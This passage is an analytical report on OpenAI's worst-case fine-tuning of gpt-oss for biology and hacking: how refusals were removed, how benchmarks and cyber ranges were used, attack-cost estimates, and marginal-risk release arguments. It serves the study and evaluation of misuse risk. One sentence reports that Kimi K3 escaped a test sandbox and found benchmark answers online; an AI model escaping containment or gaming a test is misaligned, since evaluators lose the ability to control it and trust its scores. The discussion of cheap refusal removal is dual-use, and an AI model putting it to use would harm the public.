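Besides removing refusals, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at the biology needed to make biological weapons. Wallace and colleagues took a copy of the larger model's weights from shortly before the end of training and trained it further with reinforcement learning. They used the model's highest reasoning setting, which makes it write out the most reasoning before it answers.

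During this run the model could break off its reasoning to search the web, read the results and carry on. Its practice material was of five kinds:

- public question sets in biology and chemistry
- OpenAI's private question sets in the same fields, one of which it made with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens
- laboratory procedures from the internet in which o3 had planted mistakes for the model to find
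- the web-research tasks that OpenAI had used to train Deep Research
- the prompts that OpenAI used to remove the model's refusals

Planting the mistakes makes it possible to grade laboratory advice without trying it out, because the trainer knows the right answer in advance. For the web-research tasks, OpenAI's *deep research* system card explains that a reasoning model instead grades each answer against a known correct answer or, for open-ended tasks, against a rubric.

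### Why browsing and debugging

The released gpt-oss could already use a browser, but Wallace and colleagues trained it to browse better because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk. A browser also makes up for the model's poor memory for facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss without a browser answered 16.8% of the questions correctly and 78.2% wrongly.

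Protocol debugging means working out why a laboratory procedure failed and how to fix it. The team chose it because the model lagged furthest behind human experts on this task in early experiments. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fell short only on debugging. A model that also matched the experts on debugging would have been much harder to place below the High threshold.

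A beginner would also struggle to debug experiments, which often fail. A student normally has a supervisor who can look at the result and guess what went wrong, but someone working in secret would not have one.

### The tests and the experts behind them

OpenAI used four tests of its own and four from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. All eight measure written answers, and each is a proxy for a different kind of help a model might give.

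**Tacit Knowledge** is a multiple-choice test of things that practitioners know but rarely write down. Answering some of the questions would normally require tracking down a paper's authors, and others are obscure to anyone who has not tried the procedure. The test is a proxy for whether a model can give the advice an experienced colleague would. OpenAI gives two expert baselines. The 80th percentile score among individual PhD scientists is 63%, and the experts' most common answers to each question score 80%.

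Gryphon Free Response, the test on which the released model scored zero, is the only one of OpenAI's four with openly dangerous questions. They cover five stages from the idea for a biological weapon to its release. OpenAI checked its automatic marker against the judgment of a biosecurity specialist. The expert baseline of about 20% is very low for people answering questions in their own field. Detailed rubrics may favour long, exhaustive answers, which a language model writes more readily than a busy scientist does. Beating the experts is therefore weaker evidence of expertise than it sounds.

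**ProtocolQA** tests whether a model can correct errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse and removed the answer options to make guessing harder. Each question presents a common published procedure with a serious error, describes the laboratory result, and asks for a correction. Nineteen PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience took the test, and their median score was 42%. OpenAI also compares models with a higher score of 54%, which its model card calls the experts' consensus and the paper calls their 80th percentile.

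Because those procedures are public, a model may have seen the correct versions in training. **TroubleshootingBench** avoids this by using the 52 unpublished procedures that OpenAI collected from scientists. The scientists wrote three questions about each procedure. Each question introduces a realistic mistake, such as poor technique in breaking up tissue, and describes the resulting failure. Twelve other PhD scientists provided a baseline by answering one question per procedure, and the models answered the same 52 questions. The experts' 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. With 12 people, that percentile falls between the third- and fourth-highest scores, so replacing a couple of the scientists could have changed it noticeably.

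A model with a browser can look up the answers to a published test. To guard against this, OpenAI blocked certain websites, used a classifier to flag suspicious browsing records, and had people review every flagged record.

SecureBio's best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. Many of the questions include photographs, which gpt-oss cannot process, so Wallace and colleagues used the 101 questions that need no image. The published expert average is therefore only a rough guide to how people would do on this subset.

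SecureBio keeps its other three tests private, and its *2025 in Review* presents them as attempts to measure more than textbook knowledge. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with selected pathogens. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods. World-Class Biology has 70 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have.

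### Level with o3 on knowledge, behind experts at debugging

After the training, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and scored below it on OpenAI's other three tests.

| Test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | Above 63%, not above 80% | 1 point above |
| Gryphon Free Response | About 20% | Above | Below |
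| ProtocolQA | 42% (median); 54% (higher baseline) | Below both | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |

The one-point lead is too small to mean much. In OpenAI's model card, which used the release version of gpt-oss instead of the near-final checkpoint, o3 also scored highest on Tacit Knowledge.

On average across SecureBio's four tests, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also gave the model long design problems and agentic tasks, and had people probe it by hand. OpenAI's model card, summarising the whole assessment, places gpt-oss below o3 in overall reliability and depth, which suggests that it was less useful than o3 on longer work despite similar test scores.

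Chance also limits how finely anyone can rank models on tests this short. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 36% on 52 questions has a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 52), or about 6.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 13 points either way. A comparison of two models on the same questions can be more precise, because both face the same hard ones.

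Retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though OpenAI had not retrained the others. It roughly matched Moonshot's Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and scored slightly above DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA. On Gryphon, its differences from those two models and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking were within the noise. Its lead on TroubleshootingBench was statistically significant, and gpt-oss had a significant lead there even before the biology training.

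Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available. The TroubleshootingBench results make that conclusion slightly less reassuring. This was the test on which gpt-oss stood out most clearly from other open-weight models, and no model could have memorised its procedures, because they were not online.

Leading models have since surpassed SecureBio's human-expert baselines, as SecureBio reported when it opened a public dashboard of its results. In August 2025, gpt-oss fell short of experts at debugging, but a developer releasing a stronger model now cannot assume that its model will too.

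### What the training added

The retrained model differed from the released one in three ways: it no longer refused, it had a browser and more practice in using it, and it had trained on biology. The total gain on a test is easier to interpret when it is split into steps:

T − R = (H − R) + (B − H) + (T − B)

R is the released model's score without a browser, and H is the score of a helpful-only variant that no longer refuses. B is that variant's score with a browser, and T is the score after the full biology training. H − R is the effect of removing refusals, B − H is the effect of adding a browser, and T − B is the effect of the extra training in browsing and biology.

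On Gryphon, R was zero, so answering the questions at all accounts for much of the rise. The released model seldom refused on the other three tests, so any large gain there had to come from the browser or the training. Readers can use the helpful-only variant's scores in the charts to isolate the effect of refusals, but Wallace and colleagues do not quantify each part in the text. When presenting the biology results, they attribute the gains to both the loss of refusals and greater biological capability. Later, when discussing hacking, they attribute most of the biology gains to lost refusals and the browser. The two explanations are consistent if new biological skill accounts for the smaller part of the gains.

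Connecting a browser to gpt-oss requires no training, and removing refusals is cheap. If those two steps produced most of the gain in OpenAI's experiment, an attacker could achieve most of that gain for far less than the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed. The experiment therefore does not prove that only a rich and expert group could reach these scores.

Specialist training had the least effect on ProtocolQA, where OpenAI most wanted to see one. Even after practising on mistakes planted by o3, the model still scored below the experts. The planted mistakes may have been unlike those in the test, or the model may have lacked the underlying laboratory knowledge, which more practice at finding mistakes would not have supplied. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

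Some of the improvement may also be specific to the tests. OpenAI made one of the private training sets, on tacit knowledge, with Gryphon Scientific, which also helped write the Tacit Knowledge test. Training on similar material is a sensible way to look for the highest possible score, but a model can learn the style of the questions without becoming much more useful to someone in a laboratory.

### Why majority voting did not help

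The team also tried giving the model more computation when it answered. In a method called consensus@k, k copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question independently, and the most common answer becomes the final one. On the Tacit Knowledge test, adding more copies did not raise the score.

Voting corrects occasional slips but not consistent errors. Take a question with two options and three independent copies, each of which is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

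p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is about 0.65 at p = 0.6, so voting helps, but about 0.35 at p = 0.4, so voting makes the result worse. Over a whole test, gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. The flat result suggests that the model was often wrong in the same way each time, as expected when it has never learned an obscure fact.

This result rules out majority voting as an easy way to get more out of the model, but only on one test. Majority voting needs answers that a program can count, so it does not transfer directly to written advice about a failed experiment. An attacker who could recognise a good suggestion would also gain more from repeated attempts by choosing among the answers than by taking a vote.

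### Half the biology data, with no visible deficit

OpenAI had limited the biology in gpt-oss's pretraining data by reusing filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, to remove hazardous material, and by cutting several broader biology-related datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues wanted to see whether halving those datasets had left a gap in the model's knowledge that an attacker might fill.

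OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model from the company with similar scores on GPQA's science questions and on AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI had halved the biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology. They removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training mixture used on gpt-oss, so that refusals would not distort the comparison. The two models reached similar biology scores.

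Wallace and colleagues infer from this that the filtering had produced no easy safety gains and, tentatively, that attackers may not get quick gains by training gpt-oss on more biology. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that halving the data did not visibly hurt the model. Halving the data can remove some copies of a fact and leave others. If a fact appears in five documents and each has an even chance of being dropped, the chance of losing all five is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. A filter that removed every document containing the fact would have a very different effect.

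The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of filtering out hazardous material. It could isolate that effect only if o4-mini had trained without a filter, but the difference that Wallace and colleagues identify between the two models is the halving. The models may also differ in uncontrolled ways, and an advantage elsewhere in gpt-oss's training could hide a loss of biological knowledge. Similar scores on GPQA and AIME make this less likely but do not rule it out, especially as AIME is a mathematics competition that mainly tests reasoning. A cleaner experiment would train two models that differ only in the filter, as the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators did with much smaller models.

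In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, the outside AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also doubted that the filter had worked. He wrote that a good filter on virology texts should have greatly lowered the virology scores, and he saw no sign of such a drop. He guessed that the filter did very little but gave a 40% chance that it had a big effect. A commenter on the post pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how much data it removed, how sophisticated the filter was or how much effort went into it, so nobody outside the company could draw strong conclusions.

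If Greenblatt's guess is right, an attacker would gain little by training the model on the removed documents, because the model already knows most of what they contain. If the filter did work, training on those documents is an obvious way to make the model more dangerous, and OpenAI didn't try it in its attack.

### How loosely the scores bound real harm

Wallace and colleagues list that omission as a limitation because, they note, many harmful abilities depend more on combining knowledge of the world than on reasoning. This is in tension with their suggestion that attackers may not get quick gains from more biology data. Since nobody ran the experiment, it is safer to rely on the stated limitation than on that suggestion.

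The small training set also did not fully cover the relevant skills, and the model had only a basic browser. An attacker could go further by dividing a project among several agents, combining gpt-oss with other models, or having a model choose the best of many answers. A second model could also describe a photograph of a failed culture to gpt-oss, which accepts only text, though the description might not be good enough to be useful.

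OpenAI has nonetheless applied the result to later models. Its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* covers open-weight models that the company made by fine-tuning gpt-oss to classify content. Because this training added no biology or hacking data, OpenAI decided that its earlier worst-case estimate still held. That is reasonable, since such a model gives an attacker little that the original weights did not, but any weakness in the original attack also affects the estimate for the new models.

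Most of the tests are harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, which would remain a problem even if the attack were perfect. Wallace and colleagues chose them to represent bottlenecks, the steps at which a weapons project would be most likely to fail. They reasoned that a model that cannot help at a bottleneck cannot guide a novice through the whole project. This argument is fair, and the shortfall on both debugging tests is the best evidence OpenAI has for placing gpt-oss below High.

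However, the argument depends on how good the help has to be. OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model helps novices, but its baselines come from people with PhDs. Suppose a novice could solve 5% of debugging problems alone and 30% with the model. That would still be below the expert baseline of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, but six times what the novice could solve alone. These tests cannot detect such an improvement because no novices took part in them.

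Scores can also overstate how much a model would help a novice. A commenter with laboratory experience wrote on Greenblatt's post that much of the work depends on skills that are hard to write down, such as how to hold a pipette without contaminating a sample or how hard to press when crushing cells. A model may correctly describe a step that the user lacks the skill to perform. It may also give a confident wrong answer that an expert would catch but a novice might follow. gpt-oss has a high error rate on simple facts, so such errors are a real obstacle for a beginner, though access to a browser should reduce them.

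A high average score on separate questions can also overstate a novice's chance of finishing a long project. If a project has five independent steps and a novice with the model has an 80% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Being able to repeat failed steps would raise that chance, but written tests do not measure how many attempts a novice would have the time, money and patience to make.

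In the version of their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited. The tests measure answers to questions, so this conclusion also depends on a judgment about how those answers would translate into action. Greenblatt accepted that gpt-oss was not much better than other open-weight models for biological misuse, but did not think the tests ruled out High capability. He estimated perhaps a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect meet OpenAI's definition of High. His estimate for o3 was 35%; OpenAI had placed that model below High, but METR described it as close to the threshold.

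## Training for cyber capability: the gpt-oss experiment

In a separate experiment, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a copy of gpt-oss for hacking, but this time the training barely changed the scores. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm in this field to come from skilled groups that use AI to scale up their operations, whereas OpenAI's biology threshold concerns help for novices. Such groups have little need of a coding assistant and would gain most from a model that carries out attacks by itself. In the hacking tests, gpt-oss therefore had to act on a computer instead of giving written answers as it had in the biology tests.

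### Challenges and ranges

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the solver exploits a deliberate weakness in a program, website or file to find a hidden string of text, called the flag. Each challenge typically tests one kind of skill, such as breaking a badly designed cipher or working out what a compiled program does. OpenAI took public challenges from competitions such as GoogleCTF and sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels, plus a set with no level.

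A cyber range is a simulated computer network that the model must attack in a series of steps, so failure at an early step can block everything after it. OpenAI used five ranges and rated four easy and one medium. In the medium range, the model must break into an online shop and move between several machines, using a different weakness at each stage. In one easy range, it must gain higher privileges in a small network, and in another, it must set up a channel for controlling an isolated machine.

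Even the medium range is simpler than a real company's network. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for either kind of test, but they expected a security professional to solve all five ranges and most of the CTF challenges. They reasoned that a high score would not prove that a model had reached the High threshold, but a low score would strongly suggest that it lacked skills needed to carry out attacks on its own.

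### Practice, stopping point and final exam

OpenAI trained the model on the 264 high-school, collegiate and unsorted challenges. The model worked in a terminal with several security-testing tools installed, alternating between reasoning, typing commands and reading the results. It could also browse the web.

A model trained for too long on the same 264 challenges may keep improving on those without getting better at others. To decide when to stop training, OpenAI tracked the model's score on Cybench, a public set of CTF challenges that it kept out of the training. That score is slightly inflated as a final result, because the researchers could have stopped when the model happened to do well on Cybench. They therefore saved the professional challenges for the final test.

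Solutions to old competition challenges are easy to find online. OpenAI had o3 search for websites with solutions or source code for each challenge, repeated the search a few times, and blocked every site found. It also blocked any page that contained the flag, and any page that contained the challenge's name unless that name was a common security term. Wallace and colleagues saw no case of the model using its browser to cheat.

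### A gain within the margin of error

After the training, gpt-oss scored slightly higher on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the hacking tests. On the ranges, every model scored 0% unless OpenAI gave it hints.

The published error bars are probably too narrow. Wallace and colleagues describe them as 95% intervals but used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the resampled scores, which enclose only 90%. They also resampled the attempts at each challenge but not the challenges themselves, so the error bars omit the uncertainty from the choice of challenges. Wider error bars would make the small gain less certain and a larger gain harder to rule out.

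The 0% score on the ranges is good evidence that gpt-oss could not complete a long attack without help. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the training, because a model that got most of the way through a range would score the same as one that failed at the first step.

OpenAI compared the hacking results only with o3's, so the experiment can't show whether gpt-oss was already the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Biology is the only area for which OpenAI's model card discusses whether the release would advance the open frontier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested several open-weight models, with mixed results. On Cybench, gpt-oss scored 49.5% and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0%. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws in web applications, gpt-oss scored 42.2% and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5%.

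### Why the training did so little

Removing refusals and adding a browser had produced most of the gains in biology but did not help with hacking. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, and even after training with a browser it did not try to browse in 74% of its runs. Browsing yielded useful information only 4% of the time.

Most of the failures had little to do with knowledge of security. The model misunderstood how long a command could run before the terminal cut it off, wasted time on slow commands, and had trouble reading its tools' output. It also abandoned promising approaches too early and guessed at answers. On the ranges, it made too little use of the hints. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in general agent work, meaning long tasks that require planning and tool use, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that practice at hacking added little.

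Their explanation is plausible, but a training set that was too small or too easy could have produced the same result. None of the 264 training challenges came from the professional level used in the final test. Training on far more challenges, or giving the same 264 to a model with better agent skills, would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

OpenAI tried other methods, but none added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss level with o3. In one, the researchers trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions by an unreleased predecessor of o3. They also tried having gpt-oss reword the solutions first, because a model may learn poorly from text unlike its own, but neither version helped.

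In another method, gpt-oss proposed several commands at each step and chose the one it judged best. This helped only slightly, perhaps because a model that is bad at recognising promising approaches is also bad at choosing among its own suggestions.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

An attacker can also let the model keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. The pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, applies to a single task with a success rate of p per attempt. Using the model's average success rate over a whole test as p can give a very misleading answer when some tasks are much harder than others.

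Suppose that every task in an invented test has p = 0.15. Nine attempts are then enough, because 1 − 0.85⁹ is about 77%. In a second invented test, half the tasks have p = 0.3 and the other half p = 0.002. The average success rate on a single attempt is still about 15%, but the number of attempts needed now comes from

½(1 − 0.7^k) + ½(1 − 0.998^k) = 0.75

which gives k ≈ 347.

| Attempts per task | Solved if every p = 0.15 | Solved if half have p = 0.3 and half p = 0.002 |
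|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 9 | 77% | 49% |
| 12 | 86% | 50% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 59% |
| 347 | Nearly 100% | 75% |

By the twelfth attempt, the model has solved nearly all of the easier half, so the score then rises only through rare successes on the harder half. An evaluator who saw only the 15% average could not tell which of the two tests the model had taken.

Wallace and colleagues avoided the simple formula by fitting a curve with an extra parameter, α:

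pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

The parameter α is meant to allow for correlation between attempts, since a model may repeat the same mistake. When α is below 1, each further attempt adds less than it would if attempts were independent. With p = 0.15 and α = 0.5, for example, reaching 75% takes 73 attempts instead of 9. A mixture of easy and hard tasks also flattens the curve, even when attempts are independent.

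367 is a rough estimate, and Wallace and colleagues call their method naive. Their curve approaches 100% as attempts increase, so they assume that gpt-oss would eventually solve every challenge. Some challenges may be beyond the model no matter how many attempts it gets. OpenAI's standard hacking tests used only 16 attempts per challenge, so 367 is probably far outside the range of the data. The paper is also inconsistent about the target, since one chart's caption links hundreds of attempts to a score of 50%.

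### When an attacker can keep trying

Whether hundreds of attempts are affordable depends more on the attack than on the price of computing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in 2026, on short tasks that the models solved every time, an attempt cost $6.12 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 367 attempts would cost about $2,250 and $103, respectively. A long run on a cyber range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so 367 runs would cost about $17,000. Harder tasks would cost more, but all these sums are small compared with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed.

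Repeated attempts are most useful to someone looking for flaws in software that they can run on their own machines, because they can test each attempt privately and see whether it worked. If a flaw in any of a hundred programs will do, they can also skip the hard cases and take whatever the model finds first. Someone who needs to break into one particular system can't skip it if it is hard. If each attempt on that system has a probability of success of p = 0.002, it takes 693 attempts to reach a 75% chance of at least one success.

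On a live system, each failure may also alert the defenders. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of detection, an attacker would remain unnoticed through nine attempts about 91% of the time, but through 367 attempts only about 2.5% of the time (0.99³⁶⁷).

### How far the 2025 result carries over

If gpt-oss failed mainly because it was a poor agent, the result may not apply to better agents, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since August 2025. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was the first open-weight model that Irregular saw solve one of the benchmark's tasks. K3 was better than earlier open-weight models at interpreting tool output and recovering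 from failed approaches, both of which gpt-oss had done badly.

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, jointly found similar progress on a simulated corporate network, in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while GLM-5.2, from the month before, reached step 11 on average. The simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a planted route through the network. Even so, the institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had initial access.

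For a model like K3, a developer can't assume that training on hacking tasks would add as little as it did for gpt-oss. A model that can keep working toward its goal through a long attack may get far enough for specialist skill to matter. But Irregular attributes the gap between K3 and the best closed models more to reliability over long tasks than to basic security knowledge. If so, general agent training would still help more than training on hacking tasks. An attacker might then gain little from training the downloaded model on hacking tasks because it was already good at hacking.

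Z.AI has since deliberately trained a model, GLM-5.3, for hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model practised security tasks in controlled environments and scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The score alone does not show how much the security training helped, because that would require a comparison with a version of GLM-5.3 trained without it.

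Practice material has also become less of a limit. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.AI needed more training environments than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build them. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the attempts. An attacker who could do the same would not be limited to a few hundred old competition challenges.

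Anyone repeating OpenAI's experiment on a current model would also need stronger protection against cheating than a list of blocked websites. In August 2026, K3 escaped from a test sandbox (an isolated environment) and found a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

In October 2026, by contrast, Moonshot tried to make an open-weight model worse at hacking. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a version of K3 with substantially more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. As Moonshot scaled up that training, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the public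 release, the company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the full data, using a private test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version. Constantin reports 33.3% for the original K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash.

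All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. If the test is that small, the model solved only two fewer tasks without the data, a difference that chance could easily explain. The standard error of a score of 81% on 21 tasks is about 8.6 points, nearly as large as the reduction. The rise from K3 to the released K3.1 Pro would be ten tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

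That rise supports OpenAI's explanation for the gpt-oss result. K3.1 Pro went from 33.3% to 81.0% even though Moonshot had removed the security material it identified, which suggests that general training in coding and agent work produced most of the improvement. However, the filter may have missed some security material, and K3 may have learned from similar material before the extra training began.

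The hint and the source code make the task easier than exploiting flaws in the wild, so K3.1 Pro's score of 81% does not mean it could exploit four in five flaws there. Moonshot's test may also be easier than others of its kind. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but it never managed to run code of its choosing when UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By the company's figures, the released version does not beat DeepSeek's open model, but the full-data version would have. That ranking will hold only if nobody trains the missing skill back into the released weights.

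As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of that. Outsiders could try, since they can download the weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss, and retraining it would take far more hardware. Moonshot could run the test more easily because it already has the removed data. The 90.5% score gives a rough idea of what restoring the data might achieve, though an attacker who trained the model specifically to write exploits could score higher.

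## The yardstick: fixed thresholds or comparison with existing models

Moonshot defended its release of Kimi K3.1 Pro by comparing it with DeepSeek's open model, which anyone could already download. That comparison addresses marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. A developer can also assess absolute risk by checking whether its model crosses a fixed capability threshold, regardless of what other companies have released.

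Let N be the new model's score after adversarial fine-tuning, T the threshold, and B the score that the most dangerous existing open-weight model would reach after equally thorough fine-tuning. The developer can then apply either test:

Absolute: N < T

Marginal: N − B ≤ a small tolerance

A fixed threshold and a comparison with existing models can give different results. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the best existing open-weight model scores 30. A new model that scores 50 is below the threshold but adds a great deal to the capabilities people can download. If a competitor has already released an open-weight model that scores 70, a new model that scores 68 is above the threshold but adds almost nothing.

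The marginal test compares a new model with existing ones, on the reasoning that withholding the new model would not protect anyone from those already available. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning where the existing ability is cheap and easy to get. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little about misuse once the weights were public.

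### The release arguments for gpt-oss and Inkling

OpenAI used both yardsticks. Its Safety Advisory Group placed the retrained gpt-oss below the High threshold in both biology and hacking. OpenAI then concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss without being retrained itself.

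The Safety Advisory Group's conclusion relied heavily on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had already placed o3 below High, so a model that did worse on the same tests should be below High too. That inference is only as reliable as the original judgment of o3, which outsiders considered a close call in biology.

Wallace and colleagues also used the helpful-only o3 as an upper bound on what attackers could already get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. This bound is generous because outsiders have no access to the helpful-only version and risk losing their accounts if they try to get the same help from the hosted one. The comparison with o3 therefore supports the claim that gpt-oss was below the threshold better than the claim that its release added little risk.

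OpenAI's answer on marginal risk depended on when it made the comparison. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through the work, Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The changed conclusion is consistent with marginal reasoning, because a release adds less once similar models are out, even if the model itself is just as capable. But under this approach, a developer whose model fails the test can sometimes pass by waiting for competitors to release similar models.

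Thinking Machines relied mainly on the marginal test for Inkling and Inkling-Small because neither model was among the most capable available. It focused on whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It called a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, its openness to customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use.

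Those checks are sensible because a model that scores no higher than existing models could still help more people if it runs on cheaper hardware or can examine a photograph of a failed experiment. Wallace and colleagues also note that their scores don't measure how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, or how often it hallucinates.

However, Thinking Machines supports its conclusion about access only by pointing out that models of comparable or greater capability can already be downloaded. This repeats the capability comparison and doesn't answer the question of access. The company also doesn't name the models it compared with its own refusal-stripped variants, say whether it had removed those models' refusals too, or give a fixed capability level at which it would have withheld the weights. It describes its approach as a framework rather than a complete release standard, and plans to publish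 stop conditions later.

### Comparing a retrained model with unmodified rivals

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking. It used jailbreaks to get past their refusals, but its main biology comparison also gave gpt-oss a browser and left the three rivals without one. If g is the amount that equal treatment would have added to the best rival's score, then

measured lead = true lead + g

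A competent attacker can discard any training that makes a model worse, so g should not be negative. Suppose a new model scores 50 after retraining and an unmodified rival scores 47, so the new model appears to lead by 3 points. If a browser and retraining would have raised the rival to 53, the new model is 3 points behind.

The unequal treatment therefore tends to exaggerate the risk that gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues also note that most differences in the set-up favoured gpt-oss, so they could be more confident that any model that still beat it was truly more capable.

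This holds only if OpenAI's attack brought out most of what gpt-oss could do. If the attack missed an amount u, then

true lead = measured lead + u − g

The measured lead is too high only when g is larger than u. This is likely, since g is everything a rival model could gain, while u is only what gpt-oss could still gain after OpenAI's serious attempt. But g might not be larger if gpt-oss responded unusually well to something OpenAI didn't try, such as training on the biology documents it had filtered out.

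However, the same shortcut led Wallace and colleagues to underestimate, as they acknowledge, how dangerous an attacker could make the open models that were already available. If the threshold is 60, an unmodified rival that scores 55 looks safe, but fine-tuning might take it past the threshold. OpenAI's method was a cautious way to judge its own release, but it could have missed a danger that was already public.

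OpenAI reduced the imbalance in three ways. It compared the released gpt-oss to its rivals without giving gpt-oss a browser, and found that on most biology tests another open model scored about as well. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see how much browsing and further development might add to an open model. SecureBio gave R1 a browser in some of its tests, though OpenAI warns that the software connecting R1 to the browser introduced some uncertainty.

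Giving the rival models the same fine-tuning would have been expensive, and Wallace and colleagues say they did not have the capacity for it. Three rivals and two fields would have required six more training runs. At $1 million each, the least that an attacker with a seven-figure budget might spend, the runs would have cost $6 million in total. At $5 million each, they would have cost $30 million. OpenAI's engineers would probably also have had to adapt their training system to each model and find settings that worked. A badly tuned run would again have understated the rival's ability, and the error would have been harder to notice. New rivals can also come out too late to be tested. SecureBio had finished its analysis before Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were released.

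A cheaper option would be to remove each rival model's refusals and give it the same browser, since those two steps produced most of the gains in biology. A public institute could also retrain each leading open model once and share the scores with every developer. When UK AISI compared open and closed models on hacking in 2026, it made no special effort to bring out the open models' abilities, and it says its results probably underestimate those abilities slightly.

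### A series of small increases

The marginal test has a problem even when a developer measures everything correctly. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the best open-weight model scores 50. If four developers in turn each release a model that beats the best existing one by 3 points, the fourth model scores 62, which is above the threshold.

| Release | Best open model before | New model | Increase | Below the threshold of 60? |
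|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 53 | 3 | Yes |
| Second | 53 | 56 | 3 | Yes |
| Third | 56 | 59 | 3 | Yes |
| Fourth | 59 | 62 | 3 | No |

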